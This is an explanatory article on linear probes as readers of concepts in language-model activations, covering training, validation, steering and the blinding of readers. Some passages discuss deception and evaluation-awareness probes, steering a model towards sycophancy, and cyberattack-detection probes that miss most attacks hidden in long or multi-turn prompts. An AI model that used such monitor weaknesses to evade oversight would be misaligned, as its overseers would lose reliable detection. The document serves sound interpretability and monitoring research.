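# Linear probes trained on ordinary text as a measure of concept content, and their reliability on intervened model states

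## What a linear reader is and what an intervention does to a state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or whether a review is favourable. Most work with probes looks at language models as they process ordinary text. But researchers also deliberately change a model's internal activity, by adding to it or by swapping or deleting parts of it, and they can use a probe to measure the effect. A linear probe used this way, with its score taken as the amount of a concept in an internal state, is a *reader*. The score may be less reliable on an altered state than on ordinary text, because the reader was trained only on unaltered states.

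The method comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of networks that label photographs. These probes measure the network without influencing it, and the paper compares them to thermometers placed at many locations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At every layer and token position, the model computes a vector, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries, called an *activation* or *state*. A probe's location consists of a layer and a token position.

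In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector at each position and leaves the old contents in the sum. The running total is the *residual stream*. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called an MLP then works on each position separately. If h is the state that enters a layer, the layer computes

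h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion: the state at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point. (The equations leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors.)

Because of this additive structure, a vector that a researcher adds to the state after layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20. That sum also includes changes to the contributions of layers 11 to 20, because each of those layers received an altered input. Attention carries the effects to other token positions as well. The term *intervened state* therefore covers both the vector that the researcher edited and every vector that the model computes downstream of it. The researcher knows the exact change to the edited vector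 but has to run the model to find the changes downstream.

### Concepts as directions

Linear probes rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, adding a multiple of the direction to a state pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the state's component along the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version, this is true of all or nearly all concepts, so a state is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. In the weak version, it is true of only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and of edits along single directions. They also list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, including features that interact nonlinearly and concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

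*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) points out that the word "linear" covers separate claims. One is that a simple probe can recover the concept from a state. Another is that moving a state along some direction steers the output. A third is that states are additive mixtures of such directions. A linear reader depends on the first claim, and steering by adding a vector depends on the second. Concluding that a direction that works for reading also works for steering, or the reverse, requires an extra assumption.

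There are reasons for caution about the directions themselves. Models probably represent more concepts than their states have dimensions (*superposition*), in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a measurement along one also picks up a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it. Researchers also estimate directions from limited sets of examples, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that these estimates may include other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can also drift from layer to layer, so a probe applies only to the layer it was fitted on. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes that the directions stand for concepts at all. It argues that they reflect statistics of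 the model's distribution over possible answers, and that they behave like concepts only to the extent that the researcher's labels line up with that distribution.

In response to worries of this kind, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that approximate linear structure is enough if it is stable and widespread. That seems right for controlling a model, where a vector only has to push the output the right way. A probe used for measurement has to meet a higher standard, because its score should mean the same thing across states.

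### The score of a linear probe

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the state, and a single number b, the offset. Its score for a state h is

s = w·h + b,

where w·h is the dot product: multiply each entry of h by the matching weight and add up the results. The logistic function turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

which is 0.5 when s = 0, approaches 1 for large positive scores and approaches 0 for large negative ones. The states with s = 0 form the probe's boundary. A state on the positive side counts as having the concept.

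In a toy example, the state has four entries, h = (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5), and a probe for plural number has weights w = (1, −1, 1, 1) and bias b = −1. The dot product is 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3. Adding the bias gives a score of 2, so the probability of "plural" is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

Two methods for finding w are common. Logistic regression searches for the w and b whose probabilities best fit a set of labelled states. The search can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't the best solution, as Alain and Bengio note of their probes. The other method computes w directly by subtracting the average of the states without the concept from the average of the states with it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

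Researchers often measure how well a probe separates two groups of states by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three plural sentences score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three singular ones score 1, −1 and −2. The plural sentence scores higher in eight of the nine plural-singular pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

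Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy requires a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one kind of probe or text may not suit another. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an intervention raised all six scores in the example by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.89, although the probe would label every sentence plural. So AUROC on altered states can be high even when the probe's reading of each one is badly wrong.

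### Four ways to alter a state

The simplest intervention is *steering*, also called concept injection, which adds a multiple of some vector while the model runs:

h → h + αv.

Here v is the vector and α sets the strength. The vector is often the difference of averages just described, which is then called a *concept vector*, but it can also be a probe's weight vector. Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that α = 1 moves the average state without a behaviour exactly onto the average state with it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) adds that the effects of moving a state in a straight line are harder to predict when the concept's geometry is not linear.

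*Patching* replaces the state with the value it takes on a different input:

h → h₂,

where h₂ comes from, say, the same sentence with a plural subject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a way to trace where in the model a piece of information matters. A researcher can also patch only the component of the state that lies along a probe's direction and keep the rest. When the whole vector comes from another input, it is at least one that the model really produced, although the states around it still belong to the old sentence. A vector put together from parts of two states offers no such guarantee.

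*Projecting a direction out* deletes the part of the state that lies along w:

h → h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Afterwards w·h is zero. One pass is often not enough, since a fresh probe may find the concept again along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore fits a probe, projects its direction out, fits another to what remains, and so on. The aim is *concept removal*, a state from which probes of a given kind can no longer predict the concept.

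The fourth intervention moves a state to the other side of a probe's boundary. In its plainest form it reflects the state like a mirror:

h → h − (2s / ‖w‖²) w,

which turns a score of s into −s. A method called AlterRep does something similar with the whole set of directions that INLP finds. The purpose is to make the state encode the opposite value, singular in place of plural, where projection only tries to erase the value.

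The table shows each operation applied to the toy state above. Addition uses v = (1, 0, 1, 0) and α = 0.5, and the patched-in state is (0, 1, 0, −1).

| Intervention | State afterwards | Score | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Adding αv | (2.5, 1, 1, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Patching | (0, 1, 0, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Projecting w out | (1.25, 1.75, −0.25, 0.75) | −1 | 0.27 |
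| Reflecting across the boundary | (1, 2, −0.5, 0.5) | −2 | 0.12 |

After the projection, the score is −1 for any starting state, because only the offset b, a constant learned in training, remains. The probe therefore gives "singular" a probability above 0.5, even though the state has nothing left for it to read.

More importantly, the formulas for projection and reflection contain w. If the same probe also measures the outcome, the algebra guarantees that these interventions will appear to succeed, whatever happened to the concept inside the model. An informative measurement needs a second probe that was not used in the edit, preferably one fixed by people who had not looked at the experiment.

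### Why the output is not enough

Most interventions aim to change the model's behaviour. But a researcher who observes only that behaviour, without a second probe, cannot tell whether the edit changed the intended concept.

Suppose a researcher edits a state from singular to plural and the model still produces a singular verb. The model may not use number at that point, the edit may have left enough of the singular for later layers to use, or, as Barez and colleagues note of concept removal, other pathways in the model may preserve the behaviour. If the verb does change, the edit may have worked as intended, or it may have damaged another property that tends to occur with number. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that such experiments support conclusions about what a model uses only when separate evidence shows that the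 edit worked as intended. They ask for *completeness*, meaning that the target concept changed fully, and *selectivity*, meaning that other concepts did not change.

Different measures of a model's output can also contradict each other, so the result on one may not predict the result on another. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They first had the model judge a transcript, and compared its probabilities for "yes, sycophantic" and "no". Then they had it write replies, which a second language model rated for sycophancy from 1 to 10. With a difference-of-averages vector at strength 1, on text like the training data, the model's judgement moved away from sycophancy by about half of the normal gap between candid and sycophantic transcripts, but the rating of its replies rose from about 1 to 9.71. It is doubtful that the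 9.71 reflects clean sycophancy, because coherence fell to 2.88 out of 10 at that setting and nobody had checked the rating model against human raters.

A concept can be readable from a state even if no later layer uses it. A reader's score is therefore evidence about what an edit put into the state, but the output is still needed to assess what the model did with it.

### The problem of the unfamiliar state

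An experiment by Canby and colleagues shows the difficulty in a simple case. They gave BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, sentences from Wikipedia with the verb missing, like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The subject is singular, so the verb should be "locks", not "lock". They edited the model's state at the blank to encode a plural subject and wanted to know whether the edit had worked.

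The readers, called validation probes, were trained on 40% of the sentences. The probes that guided the edits were trained on a separate 40%, and the remaining 20% were used for testing. For any state, a reader returns a probability that the sentence's subject is plural. If that probability is close to 1 after the edit, the edit counts as complete.

This reader has the advantage that it shares no training sentences with the probe behind the edit, and nobody tuned it to make the edit look good. But it learned to tell singular from plural on states that BERT computes from unedited Wikipedia sentences, and the edited state may lie in a region of the space where no sentence would put it. A high score could mean that the state now resembles the ones BERT produces for plural subjects, or only that the edit moved it far in a direction that the reader weights. A low score is also ambiguous, because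 the edit may have failed, or it may have encoded "plural" in a form that later layers can use but this w does not detect.

Training the reader on edited states would include them in its training distribution, but the reader would no longer be an independent measure, because it could learn to detect traces of the editing method instead of the concept. A reader fixed in advance avoids this problem, but its formula w·h + b returns a number for any vector, so a reading of 0.95 doesn't show whether the vector came from a plural sentence or could not have come from any sentence.

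## How a reader is trained and checked on unaltered text

The labelled texts, not the formula w·h + b, tie a reader's score to a concept. Researchers start with a definition of the concept and a collection of texts with and without it. They then choose where in the model to read, fit the weights, set a threshold, and test the reader on held-out texts. All of these choices affect what a high score means.

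### Choosing the texts

Ideally, the two groups of texts differ only in the concept. If every text about ambition contained a quotation and the others didn't, a probe that detected only quotation marks would appear to detect ambition.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to avoid this. The researchers took short passages from free e-books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new examples modelled on a template, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, the examples begin "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o then labelled all the examples using a separate prompt, which the researchers had refined until its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. They kept only the pairs whose two labels differed. This left 11,854 examples for ambition and roughly 8,000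 to 15,000 for each of three other concepts (investigation, democracy and envy). Because GPT-4o wrote every example, a probe could learn how GPT-4o tends to write about ambition, and testing it on more of GPT-4o's sentences would not expose the mistake.

Human labels avoid that problem but are also imperfect. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three topics that matter to investors: environmental, social and governance (ESG). Three experts had labelled each sentence. All three agreed on only 87% of the governance sentences, so even a very good reader will not match some of the labels.

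The researcher also has to keep the label itself out of the probe's input. Bajwa and Poesio trained a deception probe on pairs of texts in which the assistant begins to state the same fact. The texts in each pair differ only in the preceding instructions, which describe the assistant as "honest" in one and "deceptive" in the other. The researchers took activations only from the words of the fact. A probe that was also given activations from the instructions could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

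### Layer and pooling

Researchers commonly choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping the layer with the best cross-validated score. In five-fold cross-validation, the data are split into five parts, and each part is used to test a probe trained on the other four. Bajwa and Poesio used this method on Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for whether a conversation is high-stakes. Hazenoot and colleagues instead combined the scores from every layer but the earliest. Combining scores works for ordinary text but is awkward for experiments that edit the model's states. An edit at layer 15, for example, doesn't change the states at earlier layers, so the combined score would mix altered and unaltered states.

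A text also produces one state per token, and the probe needs a single vector. *Last-token pooling* takes the state at the final token, which has had access to everything before it. *Mean pooling* averages the states of all tokens. *Max pooling* takes the largest value of each entry across the tokens, so a brief but strong signal survives. For a linear probe, mean pooling has a simple consequence:

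w·((h₁ + … + hₙ)/n) + b = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n,

where sⱼ is the score of token j. The score of the text is the average of the token scores.

Whether mean-pooled or last-token probes work better depends on where in the text the evidence lies. Any part of a conversation can determine whether it is high-stakes, and on conversations from a new source, Bajwa and Poesio's best mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.687 for their best last-token probe. Last-token probes did better on sycophancy. The replies in that dataset share a template and differ mostly in the last word or two, so averaging diluted the difference with tokens that were the same in both classes.

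### Fitting the weights and setting the threshold

Besides logistic regression and the difference of averages, a common choice is ridge regression. With labels y of +1 and −1, it picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The training loss has one term that penalises wrong predictions and another that penalises large weights. The penalty on large weights, called regularisation, also affects how much weight the probe gives to directions in which the training states hardly vary. Hazenoot and colleagues fitted one ridge probe per layer with λ = 200, then used a logistic regression to combine the layer scores into one probability. They trained the regression on scores for sentences that were not used to train the layer probes, so that overfitting in those probes would not bias it.

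The difference of averages has no such penalty, and it cannot give less weight to a direction along which the states also vary for unrelated reasons. Neither method is always better, though. Bajwa and Poesio found that on unfamiliar text, logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high stakes, while a difference of averages was best at detecting sycophancy.

The researcher sets a threshold to turn the probe's score into a verdict. The natural choice is a probability of 0.5, but a threshold can also reflect how serious different errors are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, a set of examples kept apart from both training and test data. A false alarm on everyday traffic had a weight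 of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. A verdict of "no attack" therefore partly reflects the large weight Google gave to false alarms on everyday traffic. A threshold chosen this way would be too strict for an experimenter who wants to know whether an edit added a concept.

The threshold also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Hazenoot and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule, using a rival method that extracts concept vectors with a nonlinear learner, the *recursive feature machine* (RFM). Choosing the threshold on the test sentences raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was less stable, rising from 0.407 to 0.659 in the worst case.

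### The probe against the model's own answer

An alternative to training a probe is to ask the model whether a sentence is about a topic such as governance. Hazenoot and colleagues compared the two methods for four models and three topics. They trained each probe on 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500 others. To get the model's own answers, they gave it a definition of the topic, asked a yes-or-no question about each of the same 500 sentences, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each cell in the table gives the probe's accuracy, then the accuracy of the model's answers, in per cent.

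| Model | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 94.2 / 93.0 | 89.0 / 80.4 | 86.0 / 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8 / 86.4 | 89.6 / 82.2 | 87.6 / 82.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 95.2 / 92.0 | 91.0 / 83.6 | 86.6 / 84.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 94.2 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 81.0 | 86.8 / 80.0 |

The probe scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by 6.1 points on average. Nine of the differences were still statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests. The probe also had a higher AUROC in all twelve, by 0.046 on average, so its lead is not due only to a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no".

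Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the model does not show in its answers. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because the probe could learn how the experts assign labels from 1,000 labelled examples, while the model had only a definition. In the same study, a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs, and no language model, reached 86.5% on the social topic and 85.6% on governance, higher than any of the four models scored with its own answers. The comparison is not exact, because the classifier's figures come from cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences, but training on labels can evidently produce a lead of this kind without any access to activations.

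There is good evidence that the probe's score tracks the topic, at least in ordinary text. The best probes came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points of classifiers that another team had fine-tuned for these three topics.

### Presence and amount

A probe trained on yes-or-no labels learns to separate two groups. Nothing in this training requires a higher score to mean more of the concept. The score could instead reflect how easy the text is to classify. For example, a short, blunt sentence about pollution might score higher than a long, detailed one.

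Hazenoot and colleagues tested whether the score reflects how much of a text is about the topic. They built paragraphs of ten sentences, of which k were about the topic and the rest were not, with 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10. They used the probe trained on single sentences to score each paragraph as if it were one long sentence. They then computed the Spearman correlation between score and k, which is 1 if the score always rises with k and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

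A probe can be compared with a perfect detector of whether the topic is present, which would give one score to every paragraph with no topic sentences and a single higher score to all the others. In this design, the detector's scores would have a correlation of exactly 0.5 with k, the number of topic sentences, even though they don't measure amount. Without the paragraphs at k = 0 and k = 10, every score would be the same and there would be no correlation. The mixed paragraphs are therefore the better test of whether a probe measures amount.

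| Method | All paragraphs | Mixed paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Probe, pooling with the best validation accuracy | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| RFM concept vectors (average of five) | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and topic. The mean-pooled probe does more than detect whether a topic is present. This is roughly what we would expect from the averaging formula, because if tokens in topic sentences tend to score high and other tokens low, the average rises with the share of topic sentences.

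The reader that classifies text most accurately may not be the best measure of how much of a concept the text contains, so researchers who select a reader by accuracy, as most do, may choose the worse measure. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the RFM vectors classified single environmental sentences with 94% accuracy, but their correlation with k was 0.41, and only 0.15 on the mixed paragraphs. The linear probes show a milder version of the same problem. For Qwen-3-8B on the environmental topic, last-token pooling was more accurate than mean pooling (95.2% against 93.6%) but scored lower on the mixture test (0.79 against 0.91).

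Even a good result on this test is limited, because the test defines amount as the share of sentences on the topic and does not vary how strongly a single sentence expresses it. The ESG labels are only yes or no, so Hazenoot and colleagues could not check the scores against human ratings of degree. Spearman's correlation also measures only order, so a score of 4 may reliably indicate more of the concept than a score of 2 without indicating twice as much.

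Most experiments on altered states read a single token position, so they cannot average over tokens. The closest evidence on ordinary text comes from Abdelwahab and colleagues, who had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present in only two sentences. They applied a last-token probe to the layer 13 state of Llama-3-8B after every word. Averaged across stories, the probability of ambition rose above 0.5 in the two sentences about ambition and fell below it elsewhere. When they replaced the current state with a running average of all states so far, the pattern disappeared, because two sentences had little effect on an average over the whole story. Mean pooling is therefore good for measuring how much of a passage concerns a concept but poor for locating the concept within it. The last-token results were also averaged over 50 stories and smoothed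 over ten words, so they give little indication of how reliable one reading at one word is.

### Whether the probe learned the labels by itself

A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so high accuracy might reflect the probe's flexibility and reveal little about the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the procedure as randomising the labels, scoring the probe on the real and the random task, and reporting the difference. If the probe does almost as well on random labels, little of its accuracy is due to the concept.

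Abdelwahab and colleagues ran a variant of Hewitt and Liang's check. They trained probes on random labels, or on activations from random input tokens, and tested them on the original data. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. This result can't rule out an overly flexible probe, because any probe trained on random labels should be at chance on the true ones. Hewitt and Liang's version can rule one out because it also scores the probe on the random task.

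Their second check is more informative. Before probing, they compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. They computed these directions from the neutral templates, so the concept labels did not affect them. A probe on 80 dimensions has 80 weights to fit to about 8,000 training examples, so it has little capacity to memorise them. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, accuracy was as follows:

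| Layer | 20 dimensions | 40 | 80 | All 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

Most of the information survives compression, so it must be in the activations. But at layer 15 the full probe is 11 points more accurate than the one with 80 dimensions, so some of its accuracy depends on directions along which ordinary text varies little. An edit may move a state much further along such a direction than any text would.

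Neither check can show whether a probe detects a concept or only the vocabulary that goes with it. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from the average of the layer-0 vectors. The model looks these up for each token before any processing, so their average reflects only which tokens occur. The appropriate comparison is a classifier given only the text, with no access to the model. In the ESG study, the best probe beat a word-count classifier by 6.8 points on the environmental topic and 5.7 on the social one, but by only 0.8 on governance, which is little evidence that the probe detects more than word choice on that topic.

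Noël found an extreme case in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. Researchers often score probes for it on a set of 400 items labelled "testing" or "deployment". The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, marked by words such as "choice" and "would", while the deployment items are real user requests, marked by words such as "write" and "me". A classifier that used only the counts of each word separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels. A probe can therefore score well on this set just by recognising multiple-choice questions.

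### The prompt behind the direction

Researchers obtain many concept directions by contrasting two kinds of prompt, such as one that announces a test and one that reads like normal use. Each kind can be worded in many ways. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text with every prompt. Noël then computed a difference-of-averages direction from each pair in ten models.

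Noël compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Between directions from different pairs, the cosine averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding tasks does not reduce this difference, since a single task was already enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (cosine 0.9925). A researcher who checks stability only by resampling the tasks would find the direction almost perfectly stable and would not notice that it depends on the wording.

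The wording can also determine a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave similar slopes on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also produced both signs.

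Noël adapted the control task to this kind of direction, too. He randomly chose which prompt in each pair counted as the test and left every other step unchanged, so the resulting direction had no information about testing. The published score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so even an uninformative direction can score above zero by chance at one layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the uninformative directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below their average in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

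Probes fitted to labelled sentences seem less sensitive to prompt wording. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence in a prompt with a question about the topic, and tested seven versions of the governance prompt on three models. Accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points for the last-token probe and by 2.4 points or less for the mean-pooled probe. But they retrained the probe for each version, and similar accuracy does not imply similar directions. Two probes can agree on nearly every ordinary sentence even though the same edit changes their scores by very different amounts. If their weight vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.37, an edit along the first vector raises the second probe's score by only 37% as much as the first's. It therefore makes sense to build a reader from several wordings and check that the resulting probes have similar directions.

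### When ordinary text changes

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so success on them shows only that a probe works on similar text. For example, Bajwa and Poesio recount that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for truth fail in elementary ways, such as on negated statements. A probe might classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It may have learned something that usually accompanies truth in simple statements, such as how familiar a pairing of words is, which doesn't change when negation reverses the truth of the sentence.

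Bajwa and Poesio observed a similar drop with their deception probes. Three of the five had an AUROC of 1 on held-out pairs. Four of the five stayed above 0.95 on a new set where, as in training, only the instructions separated honest from deceptive cases. On role-play scenarios where the lie was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.706. The new set and the role-play scenarios both test deception in ordinary text, so one can't tell from the label "deception" that the probes do far better on the first than on the second.

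The cyberattack probes of Kramár and colleagues show that a change of format alone can make a reader fail. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of attack requests in short prompts, but 99.13% when the request was embedded in a very long prompt full of code. The probe averages over all tokens, so if 100 tokens out of 900,000 belong to the attack, they contribute one part in 9,000 to the score. The probe also missed 63.32% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks.

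A different way of combining the token scores fixed the misses but created a new problem. This version keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token,

mⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·mⱼ₋₁,

and takes the highest value it reaches anywhere in the text. It missed only 1.73% of the long-prompt attacks and 5.41% of the multi-turn ones. But it raised false alarms on 13.55% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%, and on 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, up from 8.20%. A long text offers many more chances for one stretch to score high by accident, and the researchers had set the threshold on short prompts.

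More elaborate probes did better. One that finds the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, using learned weights inside the window, missed 3.03% of long-prompt attacks with 1.23% false alarms, even though it was trained without long prompts. It still missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, at 22 times the training cost. But a reader trained on altered states in the same way would no longer be independent.

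In all of these cases, the model computed its states normally from real text. Edited states can be even further from the training data. If a reader fails when ordinary text changes in wording, format or length, there is no reason to trust it on altered states. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that it will work on altered states, but it rules out some explanations for a surprising reading. For example, if an edit raises the score of a truth probe that is known to fail on negated sentences, the edit may only have strengthened whatever the probe tracks instead of truth.

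## Why the reader should be blind to the experiment

A reader is *blind* if the researchers fixed its training data, layer, threshold and direction without using the experiment's conditions or results. Similarly, a doctor who rates patients in a drug trial should not know which of them received the drug. Although a probe has no expectations, its weights and settings can still carry information about the experiment.

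A steered state may get a high score because the edit put the concept into the state, or because the reader and the edit share something that would have produced a high score anyway. Blinding is meant to rule out the second explanation.

### Four ways to lose the blinding

The plainest mistake is to steer with a vector and then read with the same one. If v = w, the score of the steered state is

w·(h + αw) + b = s + α‖w‖².

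The increase, α‖w‖², doesn't depend on the text or on the state h. In the earlier toy example, w = (1, −1, 1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 4, and adding 0.5w raises the score from 2 to 4 whatever the model does next. If w is the difference between the average states of the two classes and α = 1, the increase equals the gap between their average scores. This is true even if the classes are two random piles of text, but a researcher who saw that increase would conclude that steering had turned a typical candid transcript into a typical sycophantic one.

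Bajwa and Poesio use the same directions to score and to steer, but they avoid the problem by judging the steering by the model's outputs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses one dataset both to extract steering vectors and to monitor concepts, and it also judges steering by outputs.

A reader can also learn to detect the experiment's prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injects concepts into a model. Its vector for a word is the model's state at the end of "Tell me about {word}" minus an average over 100 unrelated nouns. Suppose someone trains an "ocean" reader with such prompts as positive examples and ordinary sentences as negative ones. The reader could separate the two by detecting a request for information. If any trace of the request remains in the injected vectors, injecting either "ocean" or "bread" will raise the "ocean" score.

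Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found leakage from prompts in their data. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and looked for a direction that separates cases where the model gives in from cases where it holds firm. They also trained probes on each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step. Heads in the first layer have mixed the tokens only once, so they cannot encode whether the model is about to give in. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, probes on 57.1% of these heads scored above a threshold set with shuffled labels, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the layers. The cases they compared within each question always involved different kinds of objection, such as an emotional one and an appeal to experts, so a probe could score well by detecting the wording.

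Even if researchers fit the probe's weights without seeing the experiment, they may choose the layer, threshold or pooling after seeing the results. Suppose an edit does nothing, and a researcher tests for a change at all 32 layers of a model and reports the best one. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other. When Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the labels for Qwen2.5-7B, the best of its 784 heads still reached an AUROC of 0.821 or more in about one shuffle out of twenty.

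Published descriptions leave many such choices open. Noël scored 12 versions of a probing procedure that were all consistent with its published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop whitespace-only tokens. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, an order of magnitude more than differences between models did.

Finally, a reader trained on intervened states can learn to detect the intervention rather than the concept. Suppose a researcher adds αv to 1,000 states and fits a difference-of-averages reader to separate them from the unedited originals. At the edited layer, the two averages differ by exactly αv, so the reader's direction is the steering vector, and the score again rises simply because αv was added. In later layers, the reader could use any disturbance that steering causes, such as unusually long state vectors.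 It might separate the two groups perfectly even if v were random, and the researcher would report that every steered state contains the concept.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar situation, but with models that were fine-tuned (trained further) rather than steered. Its probes predict which of five hidden words a model was fine-tuned on, with the base model as a sixth label. They succeed even when the text is the same for every model or has nothing to do with the word. The paper presents this as evidence that the hidden word leaves a readable trace. But each word has its own fine-tuned models, so probes that detected some other trace of the training would give the same result.

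### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have debated this kind of error since at least 2009. A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan measures brain activity at around 100,000 small locations called voxels, and researchers usually study only some of them. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn against "double dipping", or using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. This distorts the results unless the statistic of interest would be independent of the selection if there were no effect.

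They demonstrated the distortion with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a linear classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the task and the category of object with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers.

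The researchers had used both the odd and even runs to select voxels, so the two halves were not independent, despite the apparently clean split. Once they corrected this, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis therefore gave no way to distinguish the real effect from the spurious one.

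Fitting a linear probe is much like selecting voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting voxels gives each one a weight of 0 or 1, and that a linear classifier does the same with continuous weights. Choosing a layer after seeing the results is also a form of selection. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* found a similar practice in an early study of electrical brain activity, which reported that "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves".

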